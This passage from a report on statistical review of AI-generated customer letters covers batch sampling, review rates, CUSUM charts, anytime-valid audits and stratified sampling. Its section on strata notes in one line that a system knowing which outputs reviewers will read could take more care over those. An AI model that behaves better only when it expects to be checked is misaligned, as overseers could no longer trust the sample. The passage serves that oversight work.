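A little variation in the error rate between weeks is enough to make a sample informative about the unchecked letters. In the process from the previous section, nine weeks out of ten are error-free and a fault spoils 1 percent of the letters in the tenth. The within-group correlation ρ between letters of the same week is only 0.009, but the correlation between r and u is 0.95. Any error in the sample proves that this is the bad week. Since Var(p) equals ρμ(1 − μ), the clustering that makes an estimate less precise also makes a found error better evidence of errors among the unchecked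 letters.

The result also depends on what the organisation treats as a batch. Suppose the same two templates produce 50 wrong letters each, every week, as in case B. If each week is a batch, the total is always 100, so every error in the sample means one fewer among the unchecked letters. If each template is a batch, error rates range from 0 to 50 percent, and one wrong letter is a strong reason to read more from its template. No grouping would help in case A, where errors are scattered at random.

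Mood's theorem assumes that p is known, so it doesn't conflict with the confidence limits in the previous section. An organisation that doesn't know p learns about it from the sample, and so learns about the unread letters too. But if the process is steady, five errors in the sample raise the estimated error rate for last week's and next week's letters as much as for the rest of this week's. The errors are therefore a reason to distrust the whole process rather than to read more of this batch in particular.

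### The dispute over batch sampling

In January 1991, Allison and Ude argued in the magazine *Quality Australia* that, because of this independence, a sample contains no information about the batch it came from. Barnett (1991), in *The Validity of Sampling Theory*, replied that they had "got it all wrong". The batch includes the sample, and inspectors know how many defects they found there. The expected total is therefore (N − n)p + r, the defects expected in the remainder plus those found in the sample. For the letters, that is 99 after a clean sample and 104 after a sample with five errors.

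Barnett is right, but the gain is small when the review rate is low. By Barnett's formula, sampling reduces the variance of the estimated total by n/N, the fraction of letters that reviewers read. If they read 1 percent, the variance falls by 1 percent, and the standard deviation of the number of wrong letters in the batch falls from 9.99 to 9.94.

Even that gain disappears once reviewers correct the errors they find. Barnett acknowledges that if inspectors replace each defective item with a tested good one, all the remaining defects are in the part nobody inspected, and the sample can't be used to estimate how many there are. The same is true when an organisation corrects wrong letters before sending them. Barnett thought factories were more likely to use untested replacements. The equivalent for letters would be to have the AI rewrite the wrong one and send the new version unread. At an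 error rate of 0.1 percent, five such replacements add only 0.005 errors on average.

Barnett also makes a point more useful to a review team, that the number of defects in a sample follows the same binomial distribution whether inspectors draw it from a batch or directly from a steady process. They can therefore plot the counts over time to see whether p has changed. Barnett relies here on the distinction between judging a batch and judging the process behind it. Deming (1975), in *On Probability As a Basis For Action*, calls these enumerative and analytic studies. Mood's theorem is compatible with both kinds of study. It only rules out using a sample from a steady process to decide whether to inspect the rest of the batch.

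In the reader discussion under *The Truth About Acceptance Sampling, Part 1* (2014), Wheeler describes a plant that made 72,000 pieces every half hour, tested six of them, and rejected the half hour's output if any of the six was defective. He compares this to rolling dice. If 1 percent of the pieces were always defective, the plant would reject about 6 percent of its half-hours, and the rejected pieces would be no worse than the accepted ones. But if a broken machine raised the defect rate to 20 percent for a while, the same test would reject 74 percent of the affected half-hours, which would contain more defects than the rest.

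### Deming's all-or-none rule

If a sample can't separate good batches from bad ones, the choice is to check everything or nothing. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains Deming's rule for making this choice in a factory that buys parts. Let k₁ be the cost of checking one part, k₂ the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a bad one, and p the share of parts that are bad. Checking every part costs k₁ per part, and checking none costs p × k₂ per part on average. The factory pays to replace bad parts either way, so the break-even error rate is k₁/k₂. Checking everything is cheaper only above that rate.

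In one example, a television maker tested every integrated circuit it bought. A test cost $0.30, repairing a television with a bad circuit cost $30, and 0.015 percent of the circuits were bad. Testing would have broken even if 1 percent were bad, so the company should have tested none. Testing them all wasted $0.296 per circuit, or $17.76 for a television with 60 circuits.

In the second example, by contrast, checking everything was cheaper than checking nothing. In a department store, checking a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500, so the break-even mistake rate was 0.05 percent. The actual rate was 0.1 percent, so checking nothing cost an average of $0.50 per transaction, twice as much as checking everything.

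The rule excludes a review rate of 1 percent. If reviewers check a random share f of the outputs, the average cost per output is f × k₁ + (1 − f) × p × k₂. This is a straight line in f, so the cost is lowest at f = 0 or f = 1. Spot checks can be worth their cost only if the organisation acts on the results, for instance by checking the rest of a bad batch.

The table applies the store's costs to ten weeks of letters. Both processes have a long-run error rate of 0.1 percent, and reviewers catch every error they read.

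| Policy | 0.1% of letters wrong every week | Nine error-free weeks, one with 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Check everything | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Read 1,000 a week, and the rest if any is wrong | about $341,000 | about $27,000 |

For the steady process, sampling first is worse than checking everything. In 37 percent of weeks the sample is clean and the organisation sends out the unchecked outputs, which contain as many errors as in any other week. For the unsteady process, sampling first costs about a ninth as much as checking everything, because the sample almost always reveals the one bad week.

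Deming's rule requires a stable p, and faults make p unstable. *Inspecting Supplier Material* treats stability as something the buyer must keep checking. Even when the rule recommends no inspection, SPC for Excel advises inspecting enough to confirm that the supplier's process is still under control.

Applying the rule also requires estimating p well enough to tell whether it is above or below the break-even rate. Finding no errors in one week's 1,000 letters is compatible with an error rate of up to 0.3 percent, six times the store's break-even rate. Showing at 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 0.05 percent would take about 6,000 independent checks with no errors found, or six weeks of reading. When missed errors are more expensive, the break-even rate is lower, and showing that p is below it takes more checks.

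Checking everything is less worthwhile when reviewers miss some errors. If reviewers catch a share s of the errors, one check prevents an average loss of p × s × k₂, and the break-even rate rises to k₁/(s × k₂). At a catch rate of 70 percent, the store's break-even rate would be 0.071 percent, and checking everything would still be cheaper than checking nothing. That would no longer be true at a catch rate below 50 percent. The policies in the table also stay in the same order at 70 percent, with sampling first costing about $450,000 for the steady process and $180,000 for the unsteady one, compared with $400,000 for checking everything.

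The cost of a missed error may be the hardest number to obtain. The factory version of the rule assumes that a bad part always makes the finished product fail its final test, so the company sees every failure and knows the repair bill. But when a letter contains a silent error, the customer bears the cost, perhaps months later, and the organisation may never hear of it.

### Why a good process still needs sampling

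Hald (1978), in *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes*, combined the costs and the variation between batches in one model. In it, a producer samples every batch and accepts or rejects the batch based on the result. Under normal conditions each batch has its own error rate, and in Hald's experience the beta-binomial model from the previous section usually fits the number of defects per batch well. Hald gives no data for this in the lecture, and batches of AI output may behave differently.

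Hald makes one exception. Sooner or later a process goes out of control and makes worse products until somebody notices and repairs it. Hald calls the batches from such a period outliers and leaves them out of the normal distribution, because past records of ordinary batches do not describe them. In this report's terms, they are the batches made while a fault is active.

Outliers are the reason to keep sampling a good process. If the normal error rate were constant and acceptable, and outliers never occurred, the cheapest policy would be to accept every batch without inspection, as under Deming's rule. A model that minimises costs over normal batches alone can therefore recommend no inspection. Hald prevents this by choosing the cheapest plan among those that meet a quality limit. The plan protects against outliers, but it adds the cost of the checks and of rejecting some normal batches by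 mistake.

The right limit on the error rate depends on where the damage occurs. If each batch has to be acceptable, producers can choose the highest error rate they will tolerate and require that a batch at that rate passes only 10 percent of the time. If batches are mixed in a storeroom before delivery, a limit on the average error rate after inspection is enough. Producers who know the cost of a missed defect can instead use the break-even rate and design the plan so that a batch at that rate passes half the time.

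These limits lead to very different sample sizes for large batches. Suppose error rates vary continuously and some normal batches are worse than the limit. With a limit for each batch, the best sample size eventually grows in proportion to N^(2/3), where N is the batch size, so a batch ten times as large needs about 4.6 times as many checks. With a limit on the average, the best sample size levels off however large the batches become. Hald found this surprising. It happens because good batches can compensate for ordinary bad ones in the average, so the sample has to protect only against outliers.

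For the letters, a limit on the average makes sense if the total harm is the sum of the harm to each customer. But if 1,000 wrong letters in one week would force a public recall, the organisation needs a limit for each batch.

Once the producer has chosen the right model, the exact sample size matters little. Hald measures the cost of a plan by its regret, meaning the cost beyond what ordinary defects make unavoidable. For large batches with a limit on each one, taking n checks when the best number is n* multiplies the minimum regret by

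(n/n* + 2√(n*/n)) / 3.

Doing half the best number of checks raises the regret by 11 percent, and doing twice the best number raises it by 14 percent. If its model is right, an organisation that can't decide between checking 1,000 and 2,000 letters a week therefore loses little by choosing either.

Wrongly assuming a constant error rate can make inspection more expensive, especially for large batches. Hald tested the classical inspection plans, which assume that all normal batches have the same error rate, on a process in which 5 percent of normal batches exceeded the tolerable rate. The extra cost depended on the number of defects in a just-tolerable batch, which is the batch size times the tolerable rate. When this number was between 10 and 200, the classical plans cost at most about 6 percent more than the best ones. The difference was 11 percent at 1,000 defects and 23 percent at 2,000.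 Hald gives the modest size of most factory batches as one reason the classical plans had worked well in practice. A weekly batch of 100,000 letters with a tolerable error rate of 1 percent already reaches 1,000 defects, and the assumption becomes more expensive for larger streams of AI output.

Hald also objects to choosing a plan by fixing the producer's and consumer's risks at conventional values such as 5 and 10 percent. Hald would use this approach only as a last resort, and even then would set the two risks according to the batch size and the costs. A 10 percent chance of releasing a bad batch is more serious for a batch of 100,000 letters than for one of 200.

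## How high must the review rate be to catch a fault soon after it starts?

The number of wrong letters a fault produces before reviewers notice it depends mainly on the review rate, f, and the catch rate, s.

### Wrong letters before the first catch

Reviewers find a given wrong letter with probability f × s. Let M be the average number of wrong letters that a fault produces, up to and including the first one reviewers catch. The fault always produces at least one. With probability 1 − f × s that letter escapes and the count starts again, so

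M = 1 + (1 − f × s) × M, which gives M = 1 / (f × s).

If reviewers read 1 percent of the letters (f = 0.01) and recognise 60 percent of the wrong ones they read (s = 0.6), they catch a fault after an average of 167 wrong letters (M = 167), counting the one they catch. But some faults last much longer. The probability that reviewers miss all of the first n wrong letters is (1 − f × s)^n, which falls to 5 percent at n = 498. About one fault in 20 therefore produces 500 or more wrong letters before reviewers catch one.

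The formula does not include the share of the output that the fault affects. A fault that spoils 1,000 letters a week and one that spoils 50 a week both produce 167 wrong letters on average before a reviewer catches them. The larger fault reaches that number in just over a day, and the smaller one takes more than three weeks.

The number of letters lost per fault doesn't depend on the weekly volume either. An organisation that sends 10,000 letters a week and reads 1 percent of them also loses 167 letters per fault, although its reviewers read only 100 letters a week. The strength of the evidence from a clean sample, by contrast, depends on the number of checks.

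An organisation can also set its review rate, f, from the number of wrong letters it will tolerate per fault, L. To keep the average loss at L, it needs f = 1/(s × L). To stay within L in 95 percent of faults, it needs about three times that rate. The table assumes a catch rate, s, of 60 percent.

| Tolerated wrong letters per fault | Review rate if L is the average | Review rate if 95% of faults must stay within L |
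|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.3% | 9.7% |
| 100 | 1.7% | 4.9% |
| 500 | 0.33% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.17% | 0.50% |

Costs can settle what to tolerate. Suppose λ new faults start each week, the organisation sends N letters, a check costs k₁ and a wrong letter costs k₂. Checks then cost N × f × k₁ a week, and faults cost λ × k₂/(f × s). The sum is lowest at

f = √(λ × k₂ / (N × k₁ × s)).

The best review rate is 5.8 percent, assuming the department store's costs from the previous section ($0.25 per check and $500 per missed error), 100,000 letters a week and one new fault every ten weeks. Reviewing only 1 percent would cost about three times as much in total. Deming's all-or-none rule does not apply because a check that exposes a fault also prevents the wrong letters that would have followed.

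### Delays, blind spots and short faults

The formula covers only the period until the first letter that reviewers will catch goes out. If they read it two days later, the fault can produce wrong letters for two more days. The table shows the effect at f = 1 percent and s = 60 percent.

| Wrong letters a week | Average time to the first catch | Added by a two-day delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
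| 50 | 3.3 weeks | 14 | 181 |
| 1,000 | 1.2 days | 286 | 452 |
| 10,000 | 2.8 hours | 2,857 | 3,024 |

For a large fault, almost all the damage comes from the delay in reading the sample. Doubling the review rate would save only 83 letters per fault, while reading the sample on the same day could save more than a thousand. The time needed to find the cause and switch it off adds to the damage in the same way.

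An average catch rate can hide faults that reviewers rarely notice. If reviewers recognise 90 percent of the errors from half of the fault types and 30 percent from the other half, the average is still 60 percent. But the easy faults produce an average of 111 wrong letters before the first catch and the hard ones 333, for an overall mean of 222. Reviewers catch 95 percent of faults within about 770 wrong letters, compared with 498 if they recognise 60 percent of the errors from every fault type.

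Some faults end before anyone catches them. If a fault makes only 50 wrong letters, reviewers have a 26 percent chance of catching at least one. Raising that chance to 95 percent would take a review rate of 9.7 percent. Short faults can therefore recur for months without appearing in the records.

If reviewers read their whole daily quota first thing in the morning, a fault that starts at ten cannot be caught until the next day. Spreading the checks evenly through the day avoids this delay. For a fault that spoils every letter, even spacing also works better than random selection, as reading every hundredth letter cuts the average loss from 167 to about 117. This advantage shrinks in proportion to the share of letters affected, and is negligible for a fault that spoils one letter in 100.

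### How clinical laboratories space their checks

Clinical laboratories face the same problem with machines that analyse blood. Staff regularly run control samples with known values to check whether a machine still works.

Laboratories have long scheduled quality controls by time. US rules require controls at least once on each day of testing, as Parvin, Yundt-Pacheco and Williams explain in *Frequency of QC Testing*. *Internal quality control* summarises international surveys in which 49 percent of laboratories ran controls once a day in 2017 and 54 percent did in 2021. Only 9 percent in 2017 set the interval by the number of patient samples.

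Yundt-Pacheco and Parvin (2008), in *The impact of QC frequency on patient results*, show that when controls are scheduled by time, a fault produces more bad results in a busier laboratory. Suppose two laboratories run the same two controls every morning, but one tests 100 patients a day and the other 200. If a serious malfunction starts at midday, the first produces 50 bad results before the next control and the second produces 100.

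They propose basing the schedule on the expected number of unacceptable patient results that a fault causes. If the laboratory releases results immediately and the fault ruins all of them, the expected number is half the patients between two controls, since the fault is equally likely to start anywhere in the interval. If the laboratory instead holds results until the next control passes, a large fault makes that control fail and no bad results go out.

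With this holding rule, medium-sized faults do the most harm. Small shifts in a machine's readings rarely make a result unacceptable, and the closing control catches large ones. Yundt-Pacheco and Parvin therefore find the fault size expected to produce the most bad results and choose an interval that keeps that number below one. In their example, a modest improvement in the machine's precision lengthens the interval from 57 patients to 394.

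According to *Analytical Sigma metrics*, Parvin's model was too complicated for most laboratories until other researchers turned it into simple charts from 2016 onwards. In *Risk-based redesign of internal quality control procedures for emergency immunoassays*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2026) used such a chart to plan controls for five Chinese laboratories. The chart gave two controls per 1,000 patient samples for the most reliable tests and six per 45 for the least reliable, a 67-fold difference in the checking rate. The laboratories' own schedules had used the same number of controls for every test they checked. Under the new plans, the median rate would fall from 8.7 to 2.0 controls per 100 samples. Xiao and colleagues calculated these plans from past records and did not measure how many bad results the plans would let through.

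*Refining quality control strategies in highly automated laboratories* (Costa-Pallaruelo, García-Osuna and colleagues, 2025) describes a Spanish hospital that checks more strictly when a process starts, because errors are more likely then. The start-up rule has to detect at least 90 percent of important errors. Once the machine has passed, the hospital switches to a lighter rule, chosen to raise a false alarm no more than 5 percent of the time. An organisation could likewise read more letters for a few days after each model update or template change.

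Parvin's model assumes that a fault stays the same size until somebody detects it. Schmidt, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *Precision quality control*, question this assumption because a machine that drifts once may drift again, and they offer a model that allows further shifts. Westgard QC's *Quality Requirements and Standards* replies that nobody knows how often such shifts occur or how large they are, whereas Parvin's method needs only the worst case. Nobody knows this for AI faults either, which is a reason to prefer a formula that doesn't depend on the fault's size.

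Holding results would help with letters as well. If the organisation holds each weekly batch until reviewers have read 1,000 letters, and catching one wrong letter is enough to expose the fault, then a fault that spoils 1 percent of letters would let out only about two wrong letters on average, because the first affected batch almost never passes. A fault that spoils 0.1 percent would let out about 122. Every wrong letter counts in full, however small the fault, so here the smallest faults do the most damage, and the average approaches 167 wrong letters as the share spoiled shrinks towards zero.

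Control samples are harder to adapt to AI. A miscalibrated machine distorts nearly every reading, so one or two controls can reveal the problem. The AI equivalent would be a set of test prompts with known answers, but these reveal only faults that affect those prompts. Any test run in a fresh session would have missed the Claude Code bug that appeared after a session had been idle for an hour.

### Charts for rare errors

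Catching the first error reveals a fault only if somebody recognises it as more than an isolated mistake. Reviewers who catch every error they read find about one even in a normal week. They can investigate each one, or they can use a control chart to detect when errors are arriving unusually fast and investigate only then. The charts use recorded errors, so if reviewers miss some of the errors they read, the organisation first has to multiply its error rates by the catch rate, s.

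The traditional control chart counts errors in groups of fixed size and raises an alarm if a group contains too many. This works badly when errors are rare, because most groups contain none. An alternative is to count the correct letters between errors. *A Closer Look at the Equivalence of Bernoulli and Geometric CUSUM* traces this idea to a 1983 paper by Calvin. At a normal error rate of 0.1 percent, the gap averages about 1,000 letters, and a much shorter gap is suspicious.

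The simplest rule of this kind raises an alarm when two errors fall within m checks. With m = 21, it would raise a false alarm on the letters about every 51,000 checks, or once a year. It would take about 50 checks to detect a rise in the error rate to 5 percent, but about 3,500 to detect a rise to 0.4 percent, because it uses only the latest gap between errors.

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart keeps that information in a running score. Let p₀ be the normal error rate and p₁ a higher rate that the organisation wants to detect quickly. Each error adds ln(p₁/p₀) to the score, and each correct letter adds ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)), which is slightly negative. The score never falls below zero, and the chart raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold.

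Mousavi and Reynolds, in *Monitoring Markov Dependent Observations with a Log-Likelihood Based CUSUM*, give a design for p₀ = 0.1 percent and p₁ = 0.4 percent. In whole numbers, each error adds 461 points, each correct letter subtracts one, and the alarm sounds at 1,330. Here is a short run:

| Letters read | Result | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 600 | All correct | 0 |
| 601 | Error | 461 |
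| 602 to 751 | All correct | 311 |
| 752 | Error | 772 |
| 753 to 952 | All correct | 572 |
| 953 | Error | 1,033 |
| 954 to 1,053 | All correct | 933 |
| 1,054 | Error | 1,394 (alarm) |

If nothing is wrong and the checks are independent, this chart gives a false alarm about once every 50,760 checks. It takes about 1,400 checks to detect a rise to 0.4 percent, less than half as many as the two-error rule takes. A higher threshold would make false alarms rarer but detection slower.

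Mousavi and Reynolds also compare a CUSUM with a traditional chart that raises an alarm at three errors in a group of 400. Successive checks have a correlation of 0.05 in this comparison, and both charts give a false alarm about every 32,500 checks.

| Error rate after the fault starts | Checks until alarm, groups of 400 | Checks until alarm, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 7,153 | 5,191 |
| 0.4% | 1,828 | 1,291 |
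| 0.8% | 672 | 480 |
| 2% | 341 | 166 |
| 5% | 252 | 60 |

Correlation between successive checks causes extra false alarms. If the threshold stays the same, a correlation of 0.10 shortens the interval between false alarms from 50,760 checks to about 24,650. Successive checks could be correlated if reviewers read several letters from one template in a row. Mixing the letters before review reduces the problem, and Mousavi and Reynolds offer a modified chart that takes the previous result into account.

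A CUSUM is easy to maintain by hand. Reynolds and Stoumbos showed in 1999 that a chart updated after every item is equivalent to one based on the number of items between errors, so reviewers need to update the score only when they find an error. *Choosing parameter values for a geometric CUSUM chart* has tables of settings for normal error rates from 4 down to 0.1 percent, and explains how to extend them to 0.01 percent.

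Waiting for a chart to signal lets more wrong letters through than investigating every error. At a review rate of 1 percent, a fault that raises the error rate from 0.1 to 0.4 percent has produced about 400 extra wrong letters by the time reviewers have read 1,400 letters. If they caught every error they read and traced the first one caused by the fault back to it, the fault would produce an average of 100 extra wrong letters. However, the chart interrupts the team without good reason only about once a year, rather than the once a week that would come from investigating every error.

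A chart for the whole stream is also very unlikely to detect small faults. If one template starts producing 50 wrong letters a week, the overall error rate rises only from 0.1 to 0.15 percent, and the chart's score still tends to drift back to zero. Investigating individual errors is a much better way to find such a fault.

### Why repeated looks break ordinary tests

An ordinary significance test gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time only if it is run once, at a sample size fixed in advance. Someone who watches the review results and runs a separate test each week for ten weeks has a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Adding each new letter to the earlier ones and retesting the total does not help. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a person who keeps looking at the p-value is certain to reject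 a true hypothesis eventually.

Anytime-valid tests keep the overall chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit, no matter how often people check the results or when they stop. Such a test can be thought of as a series of bets against the claim that the error rate is at most 0.1 percent. A reviewer starts with one unit of money and stakes all of it on every letter. If the bet is designed for a true rate of 0.4 percent, a wrong letter multiplies the money by 0.004/0.001 = 4, and a correct one multiplies it by 0.996/0.999, or about 0.997.

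If the error rate really is 0.1 percent, the average multiplier is 0.001 × 4 + 0.999 × 0.997 = 1, so the reviewer can't expect to gain. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the money ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. For α = 5 percent, the reviewer can reject the claim as soon as the money reaches 20. Three errors are enough if the reviewer has read no more than 386 correct letters. Statisticians call the running total an e-process.

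The logarithm of the money changes by the same amounts as the CUSUM score, but the CUSUM never falls below zero, which amounts to giving the reviewer a fresh unit of money after every losing streak. It can therefore react quickly to a fault that starts late, but it will eventually give a false alarm. The simple betting test reacts slowly to such a fault because it never resets. A normal week with one error in 1,000 letters leaves the reviewer with about a fifth of the money, and ten such weeks leave about one ten-millionth.

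Zhou and colleagues deal with late changes by dividing the initial stake among many possible starting points, so the money reserved for a bet that starts in week ten is untouched until then. The guarantee still holds, but each bet starts with less and takes longer to reach 20.

### Twenty checks and rare errors

Zhou and colleagues apply these tests to adaptive audits, in which the auditor uses earlier results to decide what to check next. They define a failure mode as a group that contains at least 5 percent of the inputs and on which accuracy falls below a chosen threshold. The auditor can test the claim that such a group exists, or the claim that their own strategy would eventually find one. If the auditor rejects the second claim, the system passes the audit.

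The auditor was a program that predicted which answers were likely to be wrong and checked those first. In the first experiment, it could check up to 250 of 448 difficult science questions, with an accuracy threshold of 85 percent. The researchers simulated the right and wrong answers. They set the accuracy for chemistry, which made up 42 percent of the questions, at 25 to 40 percent in the most severe case and 60 to 77 percent in the mildest.

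Adaptive auditing found these failures more often than fixed sampling plans did. An auditor needed only 15 to 25 checks if it knew in advance where the failures were. Auditors with fixed plans often passed systems that had a failure mode because they looked in the wrong places.

The second experiment used real output from a language model that extracted social information from clinical notes. The model agreed with human annotators 88 percent of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58 to 100 percent across categories. With a threshold of 83 percent and a limit of 400 checks, the adaptive auditor learned to concentrate its checks on the weak categories. The version that combined adaptive bets with many possible starting points detected the problem most often.

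These failures were hundreds of times more frequent than the errors in the running example. The guarantee against false alarms still holds when errors are rare, but detection takes many more checks. Even with the bet designed for the right rate, distinguishing 0.4 percent from 0.1 percent takes about 1,200 checks on average. Zhou and colleagues also did not test human auditors, who may choose worse cases or better ones. Like any targeted sample, an adaptive audit can't estimate the overall error rate.

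A reviewer can detect rare errors with few checks only when the errors are concentrated and the reviewer looks in the right place. In case B, where half the letters from two templates are wrong, a reviewer who suspects one of those templates can bet on an error rate of 50 percent there. A single wrong letter then multiplies the money by 500, far above the required 20, while a correct one halves it. The letter that first raised suspicion doesn't count, because the reviewer has to place each bet before seeing the result.

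## How should checks be spread over kinds of output?

In case B of the running example, two templates have 50 wrong letters each and the other 998 have none. Reviewers with time for 1,000 letters can read all 100 letters from each of ten templates, draw 1,000 letters at random from the whole batch, or draw one letter from every template. Each plan gives every letter the same 1 percent chance of review, but their results differ widely. The last column of the table shows how far the estimated error rate typically is from the true 0.1 percent if reviewers catch every error.

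| Plan | Chance of finding an error, perfect reviewers | Chance at a 60% catch rate | Typical error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten whole templates | 2% | 2% | 0.70 points |
| 1,000 letters at random | 63% | 45% | 0.10 points |
| One letter from every template | 75% | 51% | 0.07 points |

Reading every letter from a few templates usually fails because both bad templates are likely to be among the 990 that nobody opens. A simple random draw does much better, but it takes two or more letters from some templates and none from about 37 percent of them. If reviewers read one letter from every template, the letter from each bad template has a 50 percent chance of containing an error, so the chance of finding at least one error is 1 − 0.5², or 75 percent. If reviewers catch only 60 percent of the errors they read, the chance for each bad template falls to 30 percent, and the chance of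 finding at least one error falls to 1 − 0.7², or 51 percent.

In case A, where the errors are scattered, all three plans have about a 63 percent chance of finding one. Spreading the checks therefore doesn't reduce the chance of finding an error if errors are independent. The general rule is to check a few outputs from each of many groups.

### When to read more than one letter per group

Veterinary surveys often take several animals from each herd. *Preparation for a potential outbreak of bluetongue virus in Ireland* plans for a disease that infects 5 percent of herds and 30 percent of the animals in an infected herd. For 95 percent confidence, it calculates a sample of nine animals from each of 62 herds, or 558 tests. By the two-stage formula given earlier, testing one animal from each of 199 herds would give the same confidence with 199 tests, but would require visiting three times as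 many farms.

Letters involve no travel, though a reviewer may have to read a template's source documents before judging the first letter. Suppose this takes as long as reading t letters. Checking m letters from each of g templates then takes g × (t + m) units of time, and the variance of the estimated long-run error rate is proportional to [1 + (m − 1)ρ]/(g × m). For a given amount of time, the variance is lowest at

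m = √(t × (1 − ρ)/ρ).

If the preparation for each template takes as long as checking four letters, it is best to check two letters per template when ρ is 0.5 and four when ρ is 0.2. If no preparation is needed, it is best to check one letter per template.

### Strata that follow shared causes

A stratum is a class of outputs, defined before sampling, that gets its own review rate. *Design-Based Approach for Analysing Survey Data in Veterinary Research* (2021) explains that surveyors sample every stratum but only some of the clusters in a two-stage survey. Reviewers who read every letter from ten templates are treating templates as clusters, while those who read one letter from every template are treating them as strata.

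Good strata separate outputs that can fail for different reasons. For the letters, strata can be based on language and on the properties already recorded for estimating ρ, such as template, source documents, model version and hour. A stratum for each hour or day ensures that some checks fall soon after a fault starts. A new model version should get its own stratum on the day it goes live, since its errors may have little in common with those of the old one. Strata based on customer surname or letter length are easy to define but useful only if they happen to correlate with a cause of errors.

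Combining all these properties would produce far more strata than checks. One solution is to sort the week's letters by model version, language, source and template, cut the sorted list into 1,000 runs of 100 neighbours, and draw one letter at random from each run. Every letter keeps its 1 percent chance of review, and no large block of similar letters can go unchecked. The draw must be unpredictable, because a person or system that knows which outputs reviewers will read can take more care over those.

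A weekly draw would delay the reading by days, so the organisation may prefer to sort and draw each day. A run of 100 letters then mixes about seven templates, and some templates go a week without a check. In case B, the chance of finding an error during the week falls from 75 to about 65 percent, which is still slightly better than with a simple random draw.

### When nobody knows the true grouping

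An organisation rarely knows in advance what the outputs affected by its next fault will have in common. Choosing strata on a wrong guess does little harm if each stratum gets checks in proportion to its size. *PSALM* (Zhou, Poon and colleagues, 2025) describes this result from software testing, where testers divide a program's possible inputs into classes. However they divide the inputs, proportional sampling is at least as likely as random sampling to find a failure.

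A proportional sample is never more likely to miss every error than a simple random sample of the same size. Suppose stratum i contains a share wᵢ of the outputs and has an error rate of pᵢ. A proportional sample of n checks gives the stratum wᵢn of them, and they are all clean with probability (1 − pᵢ)^(wᵢn). Multiplying over the strata gives the chance that the whole sample is clean, which is Gⁿ, where G is the weighted geometric mean of the strata's shares of correct outputs. For n independent random checks, that chance is Aⁿ, where A is the weighted arithmetic mean of the same shares. A geometric mean is never larger than the corresponding arithmetic mean, so Gⁿ is never larger than Aⁿ.

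The two means are equal when every stratum has the same error rate. If a fault affects one letter in 1,000 whatever its template, drawing one letter per template is no better than drawing at random. This may explain the weak results of early experiments. According to *STADS* (2018), Duran and Ntafos found that testing one or more inputs from every class did only slightly better than random testing, and Hamlet and Taylor later confirmed this.

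The guarantee also requires checks to be allocated in proportion to stratum size. If an organisation splits its checks equally between a stratum of 90,000 letters and one of 10,000, and the fault is in the larger one, it may do worse than with no strata. A small stratum's proportional share may not be a whole number of checks, but sorting the list avoids the need to round.

When reviewers don't know how to group outputs, they can use similarity between outputs instead. In adaptive random testing, a tester favours new inputs that are far from those the program has already handled correctly, because inputs that cause failures tend to be close together. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (2020) describes several ways to measure this distance, and a variant that divides the inputs into regions and chooses a region for each new test. Reviewers could likewise favour letters whose text or source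 differs most from those they have already found correct.

*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) provides some evidence that AI failures tend to occur on similar prompts. The model Qwen 2.5 7B answered 5,694 safety-test prompts five times each. In a separate run with 150 answers per prompt, 790 of the 4,923 prompts without an early failure produced an unsafe answer. A program trained only on the early results ranked these 4,923 prompts by risk, and the top 10 percent contained 25.4 percent of the hidden failures. Ranking prompts only by their similarity to ones that had already failed worked almost as well.

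These failures were much more common than the letter errors, occurring in 7.5 percent of answers. An automated judge labelled them. For a second model, which failed 0.63 percent of the time, the top 10 percent of prompts contained only 18.7 percent of the hidden failures. A review team that finds one error a week would have very few known failures to compare new letters with. Until it has more, spreading checks over dissimilar letters is the more practical use of similarity.

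### Allocation for estimating the overall error rate

Once an organisation has divided its output into strata, it can review each stratum at a different rate. The best rates depend on whether it wants a precise estimate or less harm.

For a precise estimate, the classical answer is Neyman allocation, which Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, trace to a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman. The variance of the estimated overall rate contains a term for each stratum h that is proportional to

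(N_h × S_h)² / n_h,

where N_h is the stratum's size, n_h is its number of checks and S_h is the standard deviation of the outcome within it. An extra check in the stratum lowers this term by about (N_h × S_h)²/n_h². With a fixed total, the best allocation is the one at which an extra check would help equally in every stratum. This happens when n_h is proportional to N_h × S_h. If checks in a stratum cost c_h each, the number is proportional to N_h × S_h/√c_h.

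For a yes-or-no outcome, S_h is √(p_h(1 − p_h)), or about √p_h when errors are rare, so the review rate should rise with the square root of the error rate. Suppose 80,000 simple letters contain 20 errors and 20,000 complicated ones contain 80. The error rate is 16 times as high in the complicated letters, so their review rate should be four times as high. With 1,000 checks in total, each kind gets about 500. This reduces the typical error of the estimate to 0.08 percentage points, from 0.10 under a proportional split of 800 and 200.

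That modest gain requires knowing the error rates beforehand. Organisations can try to estimate them from a small pilot, but when errors are rare, the pilot may find none in a stratum. The estimated S_h is then zero, and the stratum gets few further checks or none. Morikawa and colleagues simulated five strata with error rates from 2 to 35 percent. Two rules that relied directly on pilot estimates had squared errors up to 38 and 79 times that of the ideal allocation. Giving every stratum the same number of checks kept the squared error within 1.5 times the ideal. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a similar finding by Cai and Rafi, that a small pilot can make Neyman allocation less efficient than an equal split.

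TS-Neyman, which Morikawa and colleagues propose, accounts for uncertainty about each stratum's variance and stayed within about 15 percent of the ideal. They still recommend a minimum number of checks per stratum, because an allocation designed to estimate one average can leave too few checks for small groups that matter for safety.

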